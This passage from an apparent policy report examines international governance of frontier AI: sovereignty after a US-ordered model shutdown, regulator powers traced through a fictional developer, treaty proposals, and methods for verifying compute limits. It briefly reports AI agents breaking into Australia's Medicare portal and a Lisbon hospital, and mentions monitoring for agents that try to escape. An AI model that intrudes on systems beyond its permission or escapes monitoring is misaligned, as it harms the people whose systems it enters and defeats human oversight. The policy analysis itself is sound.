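The practical harm was probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only a few days and few businesses could have come to rely on it. The political effect in Europe was larger. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, a European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) describes a Commission plan of 7 July acknowledging that developers outside the EU build most frontier capabilities and that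 opaque processes often determine who gets them.

Researchers disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run capable models of its own, but Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that it lacks the necessary data centres and electricity. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with the United States and should secure access to American models through contracts tied to data centres and backed by credible trade threats. But a contract with Anthropic would not guarantee access, because the company would still have to obey an order from Washington.

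An open-weight model on a European computer would keep working whatever Washington ordered, though it might be less capable. Such alternatives also limit how often the US government can use its power, because each cut-off gives foreign customers a reason to look for other models. Critics of the June order said it gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time to catch up.

World trade law offers little help because, although WTO rules restrict many export bans, they have an exception for essential security interests, and the United States maintains that no panel may second-guess a government that invokes it. The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture is a more useful precedent. It requires many countries that want to restrict food exports to consider importers' food security, give notice as early as practicable and consult importers who ask. A similar rule for AI could let a government stop a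 dangerous model at once, but require it to explain its decision within days and treat allies' hospitals like its own.

Berliner Zeitung, a German newspaper, reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in November that her government should be able to cut off an AI model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. Barbados could write this into its contracts if suppliers would accept it for such a small market, but the clause wouldn't stop an AI agent on a foreign server from attacking a Barbadian bank.

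### Whether the people affected have a claim to a say

Mottley also complained that small states often can't take part in making the rules that affect them. Her complaint relies on the all-affected principle, an old democratic idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed it in *After the Revolution?* (1970). If a decision about frontier AI affects people in other countries, it seems arbitrary to exclude them from making it because of where they live.

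Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 paper that nearly any decision could affect nearly anyone, so the principle, taken literally, points towards giving everyone a vote on everything. He accepted that conclusion, but the philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier objected to the principle because it was so broad. In Nozick's example, four men propose to a woman, and her answer affects all of them deeply, but they have no right to vote on whom she marries.

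A narrower version avoids Nozick's objection by giving a claim only to people whose basic interests a decision puts at serious risk. The pensioner in Nairobi was entitled to the savings she lost to an AI-assisted fraud, whereas a rejected suitor loses nothing he was entitled to. People exposed to a catastrophic accident would also have a claim, but people who would only have preferred a cheaper chatbot would not.

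Republican political theory offers another objection. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. He called this domination, and the traditional example is a slave with a kind master. European users were in a mild form of this position even before 12 June, while Fable 5 still worked. Restoring their access didn't change that, because Washington could cut them off again.

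People can sometimes be protected from domination without a vote, either because they can leave or because the powerful must follow known rules and answer to an independent tribunal. For example, a European company with three good AI suppliers in three countries has much less to fear from any one government.

One reply to both arguments is that dependent countries consented when they bought the technology. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that the EU imports more than 80% of its key digital products and services, and that European companies keep choosing American suppliers for their better performance and scale. The reply is reasonable for a company that could have bought a slightly worse European product, but weak for one that had no real alternative. It doesn't apply to Australians whose Medicare portal was entered without permission by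 an American company's agent.

Others appeal to sovereignty. Americans have a right to govern companies on their own territory, and they would lose some of their self-government if billions of foreigners could outvote them. But Barbadians have a right to govern themselves too, and a reckless decision in California can interfere with it. International law already recognises a limit on sovereignty. In the Trail Smelter case, decided in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. The tribunal ordered compensation and controls on the smelter, but it did not give Washington's farmers a vote in Canada.

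People abroad also benefit from frontier AI, through better translation or new medicines, without paying for most of the research. That is a good reason not to let every country veto every model. But it doesn't settle who should bear the risks, because benefits to people in one country don't compensate people harmed in another, for example by fraud.

The arguments for giving people abroad a say in what American or Chinese companies may build therefore support a right to warnings, reasons, a hearing and compensation more strongly than a right to an equal vote. People abroad have a stronger claim to a say when the possible harm is worse and harder to reverse, since nobody can be compensated after a global catastrophe or the permanent loss of self-government.

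### Where national law is enough

Ordinary market power calls mainly for stronger national and regional competition law. The United States and the EU already have the legal authority to act against dominant companies, and small countries can pool theirs, as members of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) do. A world authority would first have to overcome the disagreements that blocked much more modest rules at the WTO.

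Preventing AI-enabled coups is even more of a national task, because the best safeguard is a state in which no single person controls all the AI systems. Delaying these protections to wait for a treaty would be a mistake.

Sudden denial of access supports the case for an international rule, because the government that gains from being able to cut others off would otherwise have to limit its own power. Duties to give notice and reasons would be worth having, and they would require only a body on rung 2 or 3 of the ladder. A supranational authority that could overrule Washington on a real security threat would be much harder to justify, especially if the resulting delay let a dangerous model spread.

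The best argument for an authority above the state is that one country could gain power over all the others. Other countries' laws can't prevent this, and the leading country may not want to. But the United States and China would both have to consent to a binding limit while each still thought the other might win the race.

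## What a global regulator could be empowered to do

Regulating frontier AI involves several powers, such as demanding information, testing a model and forbidding its use, and states could give each one to a different body. Following a hypothetical model through the whole regulatory process helps show which powers national governments already have and which would require a treaty.

### One model's path through the regulator

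Halden, a fictional Californian developer, plans to train a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. At 40% of the chips' top speed, training will take about 3.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

Halden first declares the run to its national regulator, which passes the declaration on to the international body. The data centre's owner files a separate report, so officials can compare the two. This requires a national law obliging both companies to report and a treaty obliging the government to share what it learns. Proposals differ on how much a declaration should reveal. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that developers describe their training methods, data and hardware to their own government. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial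 Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose giving an international body supervised access to all the code and data, which are among Halden's most valuable secrets.

Officials then check whether the run crosses a threshold. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so the first threshold has to be an amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an initial filter, and notes that experts disagree about whether to count only the compute used in the main training run or also the compute used to improve and run the model later. After training, tests can show whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks.

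A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years Halden could match its model with 1/243 of the compute, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone therefore needs the power to lower the threshold without renegotiating the treaty. This power is significant because it can bring new companies under the regulator without their governments' consent.

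Next, independent evaluators test saved versions of the model during training and then the finished model. They need a legal right of access, including to a version without safeguards, and Halden needs legal protection against leaks. They should finish before Halden's own staff start using the model, since the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one. Evaluators also need money. The London think tank Chatham House points out that in 2023 Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

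A licensing authority then approves the model, refuses it or sets conditions, such as human monitoring of any agent with internet access. National law must make it illegal to proceed without a licence. If the authority is international, the United States must also agree in advance to accept its refusals.

The voting rule strongly affects which models a regulator approves. Imagine a panel of five experts, each of whom approves 80% of safe models and mistakenly approves 20% of dangerous ones. If they judge independently and all five must agree, the panel approves almost no dangerous models, but only 33% of safe ones. Under majority voting, it approves 94% of safe models and 6% of dangerous ones. Real experts would read the same test results and tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring unanimity would catch fewer dangerous models than in this example. Unanimity would also give each member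 a veto, which a government could use to hold back a rival's company.

Three months after release, an agent running on Halden's model breaks into a hospital network in Lisbon. Halden tells its regulator, the regulator tells the international body, and the body warns Portugal. National law can require the first report. California already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A duty to warn Portugal promptly would need a treaty. Governments have agreed on such treaties quickly before. A convention on early notification of nuclear accidents opened for signature in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

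If the break-ins continue, someone has to suspend the model. The international body could ask the US government to do it, or a treaty could require the government to carry out the body's order. In the strongest version, the body would give orders to Halden directly and American courts would enforce them. The US government got Fable 5 switched off in June 2026 with a single letter, and an international body could act that quickly only if one official could issue the order alone. An order issued that way should expire within weeks unless a wider group renews it. None of these powers would help if Halden had published the model's weights.

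A national regulator could do nearly all of this alone. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and, if the risk is serious enough, restrict or recall it. International authority adds most when other governments don't trust the national regulator, or when the regulator's own government gains from a risk that foreigners bear. The main proposals differ in which of these steps they assign to an international body.

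### Inspecting companies or certifying countries

An inspectorate like the IAEA would check declarations and report violations, but leave licensing and suspension to states. Governments created the IAEA in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, *Global AI governance*, 2024).

Under that treaty, only states that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons have to accept inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers shared an interest in this arrangement because it restrained everyone else. An AI agency that copied it would inspect Brazil but not the AI companies in California. Trager and colleagues add that referring violations to the UN Security Council is highly political and too slow for AI.

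Roberts and colleagues object that AI is too loosely defined for one central agency, that it lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology, and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture the agency. The bottleneck objection is fair for AI in general but weaker for frontier training, which requires tens of thousands of chips from very few suppliers. An inspectorate limited to the largest training runs would avoid some of these problems.

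Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The US government would license Halden, its model and the data centre it uses. The organisation would check whether American law met an agreed standard and whether officials enforced that law. Member states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

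The most original part of the proposal is that each state would have to write these trade limits into its own law to get certified. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and governments are tempted to leave it to others. Under this rule, governments would punish violators by default and would need to make an effort not to. Halden's secrets would stay with its own government, and a small country without technical staff could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

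Aviation offers some evidence that this can work. In May 2021 the US aviation authority judged that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines couldn't add new flights to the United States until September 2023. Mexico had good reason to fix the problem because its airlines depend on American passengers. In AI, however, other countries depend on the United States for many of the best models and most of the chips. If the organisation withdrew America's certificate, its members would have to cut themselves off from both. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could start a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

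*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 paper, recommends learning from aviation and shipping, particularly about tracing the causes of accidents, but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions.

A third option is to license access to models. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* calls for an EU-led body to register the connections (APIs) through which customers' software uses high-risk models. The body could revoke the access of anyone who broke its rules. This would cover Halden's customers but could easily miss agents that Halden runs internally.

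### Limits on training or on estimated risk

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Halden's run is 340 times the limit, so it would be prohibited and inspectors would have no model to evaluate. Some existing models also exceeded the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

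To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at half speed, 16 of these chips would take about 15 days to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a large run.

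Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective, so the draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. A council, initially of the United States and China, would run the system, and each country would have a veto. An international technical body could order a pause in training, and its head could immediately tighten a threshold for up to 30 days.

Whether such a strict treaty is reasonable depends largely on its premise that one superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. If that is true, even a single violation is too many. Someone who mainly worries about fraud and cyberattacks would find the treaty hard to justify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, could help authoritarian governments, and has too little political support today. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*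 (Miotti, 2023) proposed a simpler sequence in which states would agree on a cap and then negotiate the agency to enforce it.

A safety-case regime requires a developer to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Halden might argue that its model can't design a biological weapon, or that its monitoring would catch an agent that tried to escape. The regime is meant to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, whereas a compute cap blocks both. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

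The regulator could then set a maximum risk, for example a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model causes a catastrophe. If it approved 20 models a year at that limit for ten years, the total risk would be about 2%, so it would also need to limit the total. It would struggle to check the risk estimates. Even for a failure that testers could safely provoke, they would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. They can't run trials of a global catastrophe, so the estimate of that risk would depend heavily on expert judgement.

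Safety cases could help decide when to resume development after a pause. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reports that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan would make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up, so that no small group gains a monopoly over superintelligence.

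States that can't yet agree on any of these limits could start with a framework convention, which sets a goal and a schedule of meetings and leaves the detailed rules to later protocols. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took effect in 2005 without the United States.

The ozone negotiators had the easier task, because few companies made the harmful chemicals and substitutes were being developed. They also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and allowed a qualified majority to tighten existing controls for every member. Such supranational power is rare in a worldwide treaty. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no obvious substitute, and governments expect far more from it than they did from refrigerants.

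### A joint laboratory and the Baruch Plan

The most ambitious proposals would replace Halden instead of regulating it. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, though CERN cannot stop anyone else from building a collider. A monopoly would end the race because the laboratory would have no competitors, but governments would have to shut down the most valuable research at some of the world's richest companies.

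The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946. Early that year, advisers to the US government, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not prevent a nuclear arms race, because inspectors would have to work out whether each country's uranium enrichment plants were peaceful. If an international authority owned all such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

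Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations in June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities worldwide, starting with uranium mines, and would license the rest. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

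The order of these steps was a major reason the plan failed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its nuclear programme while the Americans still had bombs. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that a ban and the destruction of existing weapons come first. Moscow also refused to give up its veto, since the United States and its friends had a comfortable majority at the UN. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect against Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

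Better terms might not have saved the plan, because in August 1945 Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. But a joint AI laboratory would raise the same problem of who gives up what first. The leading country would have to surrender its lead and the others would have to stop trying to catch up, before either side could be sure the other would comply. This problem might be easier to solve now, since China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946.

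The case for international ownership is also weaker for AI because an enrichment plant has only a few uses, whereas a data centre can be used to train AI, stream films or forecast the weather. An authority couldn't treat every large national data centre as a violation, so it would still need inspectors to find out how the chips were being used.

### Agreements without a regulator

The United States and China could make a treaty and inspect each other. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and carried out inspections for 13 years without any international agency. A similar AI treaty would let Chinese officials check Halden's run and American officials check a run in Hangzhou. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a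 pause by both countries could last a couple of years before someone else did. A bilateral treaty could therefore do a lot at first, but would eventually need more members.

A club of like-minded states could move faster than a worldwide body. Trager and colleagues expect its members to share sensitive information more readily, but also expect outsiders to see its rules as less legitimate. The club's powers would depend on who joins. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call from Finland and Norway, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A club of only the signatories could set conditions for selling Halden's model in its members' markets, but it couldn't enter Halden's data centre.

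National AI institutes already form a network, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests, which can show whether evaluators in Japan and Kenya get the same result from the same model. Such tests would be valuable in the evaluation step and require no treaty. But the network can't compel a company to hand over a model, and China was not among the founders.

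Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen the existing "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. For AI, these include the OECD, the G7, UNESCO and the technical standards bodies. Roberts and colleagues want these institutions to agree on goals and share information, with the OECD temporarily providing expert advice. They point to climate policy, where governments made more progress after they stopped relying on one central bargain and started encouraging action by cities, companies and individual states. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also argued for a regime complex in 2024.

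*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) offers some support for this approach. In 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, Turbov and his colleagues found agreement on what AI governance should achieve, including accountability and data protection, but differences in how to achieve it. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses human oversight of the decision. Turbov argues that countries can accept each other's rules if the results are equivalent.

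But documents are weak evidence of what governments do. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools. The climate comparison also fits a race poorly, because one company's restraint can help its rival win. In Halden's case, several bodies might criticise the training run, but none could stop it.

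Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared one institution with many in two 2020 papers. A single body has more political weight and costs less to take part in, which matters most to poor countries that can't send experts to many meetings. It can also discourage forum shopping, where a company or state picks whichever institution suits it best. Roberts and colleagues give the example of AI standards, which at least four organisations now write.

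Central institutions, however, can be slow and can adapt poorly when the technology changes. They also have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that many do. Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed body with a coherent set of tasks could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad body might be worse than fragmentation. Forum shopping can even be useful when the main forum is deadlocked.

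States can decide how many institutions to create separately from how much power to give them. They could set up two powerful bodies with narrow tasks, such as an inspectorate for training runs and an accident investigator, and leave everything else to the OECD and national law.

### Matching the institution to the problem

The four problems behind the case for a global regulator require different members and powers. The rungs in the table refer to the ladder of international authority, from shared science (1) to the power to stop a project (6).

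| Problem | Least powerful institution that would address it | States it needs | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border harm | A convention that makes host states report incidents and warn the countries affected, alongside safety and liability laws in the host states | Host states to report; all states to receive warnings | 3 |
| Racing | A common limit on the pace of development, with mutual inspections | The United States and China, then any state whose developers get close | 4 |
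| Conflict between states | A crisis channel for incidents, and mutual access to government AI projects to rule out a sudden leap | The United States, China and other nuclear powers | 3 for the channel, 4 for access |
| Concentration: market power | National and regional competition authorities | Large markets, and small ones that pool their powers | None |
| Concentration: sudden loss of access | A treaty duty to give notice and reasons | States that host major suppliers | 2 or 3 |
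| Concentration: one state's dominance | A binding, inspected limit on the leading state's advantage | The leading state and its rivals | 4 or higher |

These are minimum requirements, and some may be too low. Warnings come too late once a model's weights are published. If the US and Chinese governments are each convinced the other will never stop, only a body at rung 6 could end the race. But if only American companies are racing, an act of Congress is enough.

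A regulator designed to address one problem can make another worse. MIRI's two-member council might be a good way to slow a race between the United States and China, but every other country would have to follow rules it had no vote on. Helping more countries reach the frontier would reduce the concentration of power, but would also create more competitors to restrain and more places where an accident could happen.

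Putting all these tasks in one institution would also delay the easy ones until countries agreed on the hard ones. Portugal could get its hospital warnings under a short convention like the one that followed Chernobyl, but if the same treaty had to limit the pace of AI development, Portugal would have to wait for the United States and China to agree on a limit.

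## How compliance would be checked and enforced

Under a treaty that limited the pace of AI development, the United States and China would each have to slow down without seeing most of what the other was doing. Neither would keep this up for long unless it expected to learn of a violation in time to respond. A common rule can therefore end a race only if compliance can be verified; otherwise, it gives a head start to whichever side breaks it.

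### Hidden progress

Developers know what a new AI model can do before anyone else does. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model of two firms that could pace themselves. They assume that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time until it deploys its AI model. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead during that time. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but can't catch up.

Whether the firms can still pace themselves depends on the hazard and on the delay before progress becomes visible. In the earlier example, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 12% and lowers its rival's by 8%. If the hazard is 3% a year, pacing works there only if the delay is less than about 3.4 years. At 5%, the firms have more to fear from racing and can tolerate a delay of about 15 years. Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is below 2%, and works with any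 delay if it is above 6%.

These periods are long because growth in the example is slow. If every rate were ten times as high, 3.4 years would become about four months. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms can shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. Governments would find it harder to admit a foreign evaluator to a secret laboratory.

### How likely detection has to be

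Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating and faces a penalty of 40 if caught. Cheating brings no expected net gain once the chance of detection reaches 25%, because 25% of 40 is 10. If a state that was caught also lost its gain, 20% would be enough.

Inspectors also have to catch cheating in time. If they have a 30% chance of detecting it each year, their chance is 51% over two years but only about 16% over six months. If a secret sprint to a much stronger model takes six months, they will probably miss it until it is over, when the cheater may be strong enough to ignore the penalty. To have a 25% chance of catching it within six months, they would need a yearly chance of about 44%.

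*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower, such as the United States and China. Both stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed, because it learns less from the leader's past work as the gap narrows. The leader therefore has 12 months to respond before the follower catches up.

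Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. After one year of the pause, the response window shrinks to 8.6 months, and after two years it shrinks to 5.7 months, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed.

In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1. The only punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. Cheating is no longer better than pausing once the chance of detecting it in time reaches 32%. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that feared for its survival would want much closer monitoring. Cutting the chance of success to 10% takes about six times as much monitoring.

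A shorter window also requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its own research, the limit falls to 11 months. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research raises the limit to over 25 months, because the pause becomes more valuable to both countries.

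Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In this scenario the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing by overtaking. The shrinking window is a more general result because it follows from the growth of compute. The window would shrink more slowly under a treaty that also limited the supply of new chips.

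### What inspectors could see

In a 2024 survey of verification methods, Akash Wasil and his colleagues separated those a country can use by itself from those that require access to a rival's sites or changes to its hardware. The main options are these:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now |
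| Satellite images and power data | Where the large data centres are | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are still there and whether they are running | Usable now, with the host's consent |
| Checks on declared training runs | Whether the chips did what their owner reported | Months to years of development |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that a government or company has not declared | Usable now |
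| Model evaluations | What a finished model can do | Early, with demonstrations on commercial models |

Chips are the best starting point for checking compliance, because few companies make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. This could begin immediately if governments allowed it.

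Nobody has a complete list of the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should do better.

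Satellites can reliably find data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if the sites use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites may be missed. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, so it could be quite inaccurate.

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to check how they are being used. A data centre can keep a record of every job, and inspectors can re-run a random sample. If 10 of 1,000 declared jobs were false, re-running 100 would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors then add up the computing time they can't confirm. A site with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, the remaining 22 million or so are less than a tenth of what Halden, the fictional Californian developer, needs for its training run.

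The difficulty is that re-running a job normally exposes the owner's code and data. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to avoid this:

1. A device on the data centre's network records a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that identifies a piece of data without revealing it.
2. The owner later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
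3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the string and check whether the job followed the rules.
4. Inspectors learn the result but never see the data.

Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work, though they acknowledge that the cost and time of installing them widely are uncertain. Scher and Thiergart estimated that designing and testing a similar kind of device would take up to two years. New safeguards inside the AI chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace old ones.

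Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated this. He thinks the method is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't assume it could protect state secrets from American or Chinese intelligence agencies.

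Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers them ready to use but of uncertain effectiveness, which depends heavily on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With ten people it is 18%. Harack and colleagues would use staff reports to support other methods but wouldn't base an agreement on them alone.

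Model evaluations test whether a model is dangerous. Inspectors need to know that they are testing the same model the developer uses, and the tests have to be good. Baker and colleagues note that even a reliable finding that a model scored below some limit doesn't show that the limit keeps anyone safe.

Methods that are weak individually can be adequate together. If three methods each had a 15% chance of detecting a six-month sprint, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 39%, above the 25% needed in the simple example. In practice they could fail together, because a government that closed a site to inspectors would probably also watch its staff closely.

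Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. A treaty signed next year would have to rely at first on chip counts, visits and informants. Those methods suit a simple rule, such as a requirement to switch off certain data centres, much better than a rule about how developers may train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing.

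Loss of secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to monitoring than money. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear safeguards. A system ten times as expensive would cost about 0.2% of what Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are projected to invest in 2026. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also reveal a country's weaknesses to its enemies. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so it may overestimate how much monitoring governments would accept.

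### What inspection could miss

Better algorithms make smaller sites matter more. A site with 10,000 chips, close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would take about 1,000 days to complete Halden's training run today. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 37 days three years from now. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does.

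Existing chips are a problem mainly at the start. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a company, about 1.1 million were in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belonged to other owners. Hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the unknown stock couldn't grow. It would matter less as the chips aged, but that would be too slow for a treaty meant to prevent a single dangerous training run.

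Military sites will probably stay closed to inspectors. The United States, for example, lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear facilities but can exclude anything it considers important to national security. A similar exemption for AI would cover the projects that rivals fear most. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting how many chips go to closed sites, since inspectors could count the chips at the factory. Harack and colleagues expect states to have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of work.

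Closer monitoring brings its own risks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could use verification tools to cause harm. Some of these tools can switch chips off, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Penalties

In Gan's model, if one side cheats on a pause, its rival punishes it by racing again. This deters cheating only if the rival would really do so, as it would in the main example. Gan also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. In that case, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower knows it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Governments therefore need penalties that don't increase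 the danger to themselves.

One way to enforce the rules is to cut off a violator's supply of chips, but this works slowly. If a country's compute would otherwise have doubled every six months, a year without new chips leaves it with a quarter of the compute it expected. But it keeps the chips it already has, and could use them to finish a six-month development sprint.

The threat to cut off chips also works only on a country that is receiving them. The United States already denies China many of its best chips, so it would have to start selling them before it could threaten to stop. Baker and colleagues think verification could make such sales possible, because the United States could check how buyers used its chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. If the United States were the violator, the threat would have to come from suppliers such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea,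 which all rely on American military protection.

Loss of market access would hurt companies that earn much of their revenue abroad, but would matter less to a secret government project. Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors judged broader economic sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of the cases they studied. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1997 that most of the successes they had claimed by then had other causes, such as military force. Both counts understate the value of sanctions as a deterrent, because no sanctions are imposed when the threat of them is enough.

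States could also refer violations to the UN Security Council, which can order every country to impose sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran got round this problem. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could likewise make the loss of chip supplies automatic, but its members would still have to carry out the cut-off.

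### The record of nuclear inspections

Researchers often look to the IAEA for verification methods, as Krawec (2026) does in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The agency's record in Iraq, North Korea and Iran also shows what happens after inspectors find signs of a violation.

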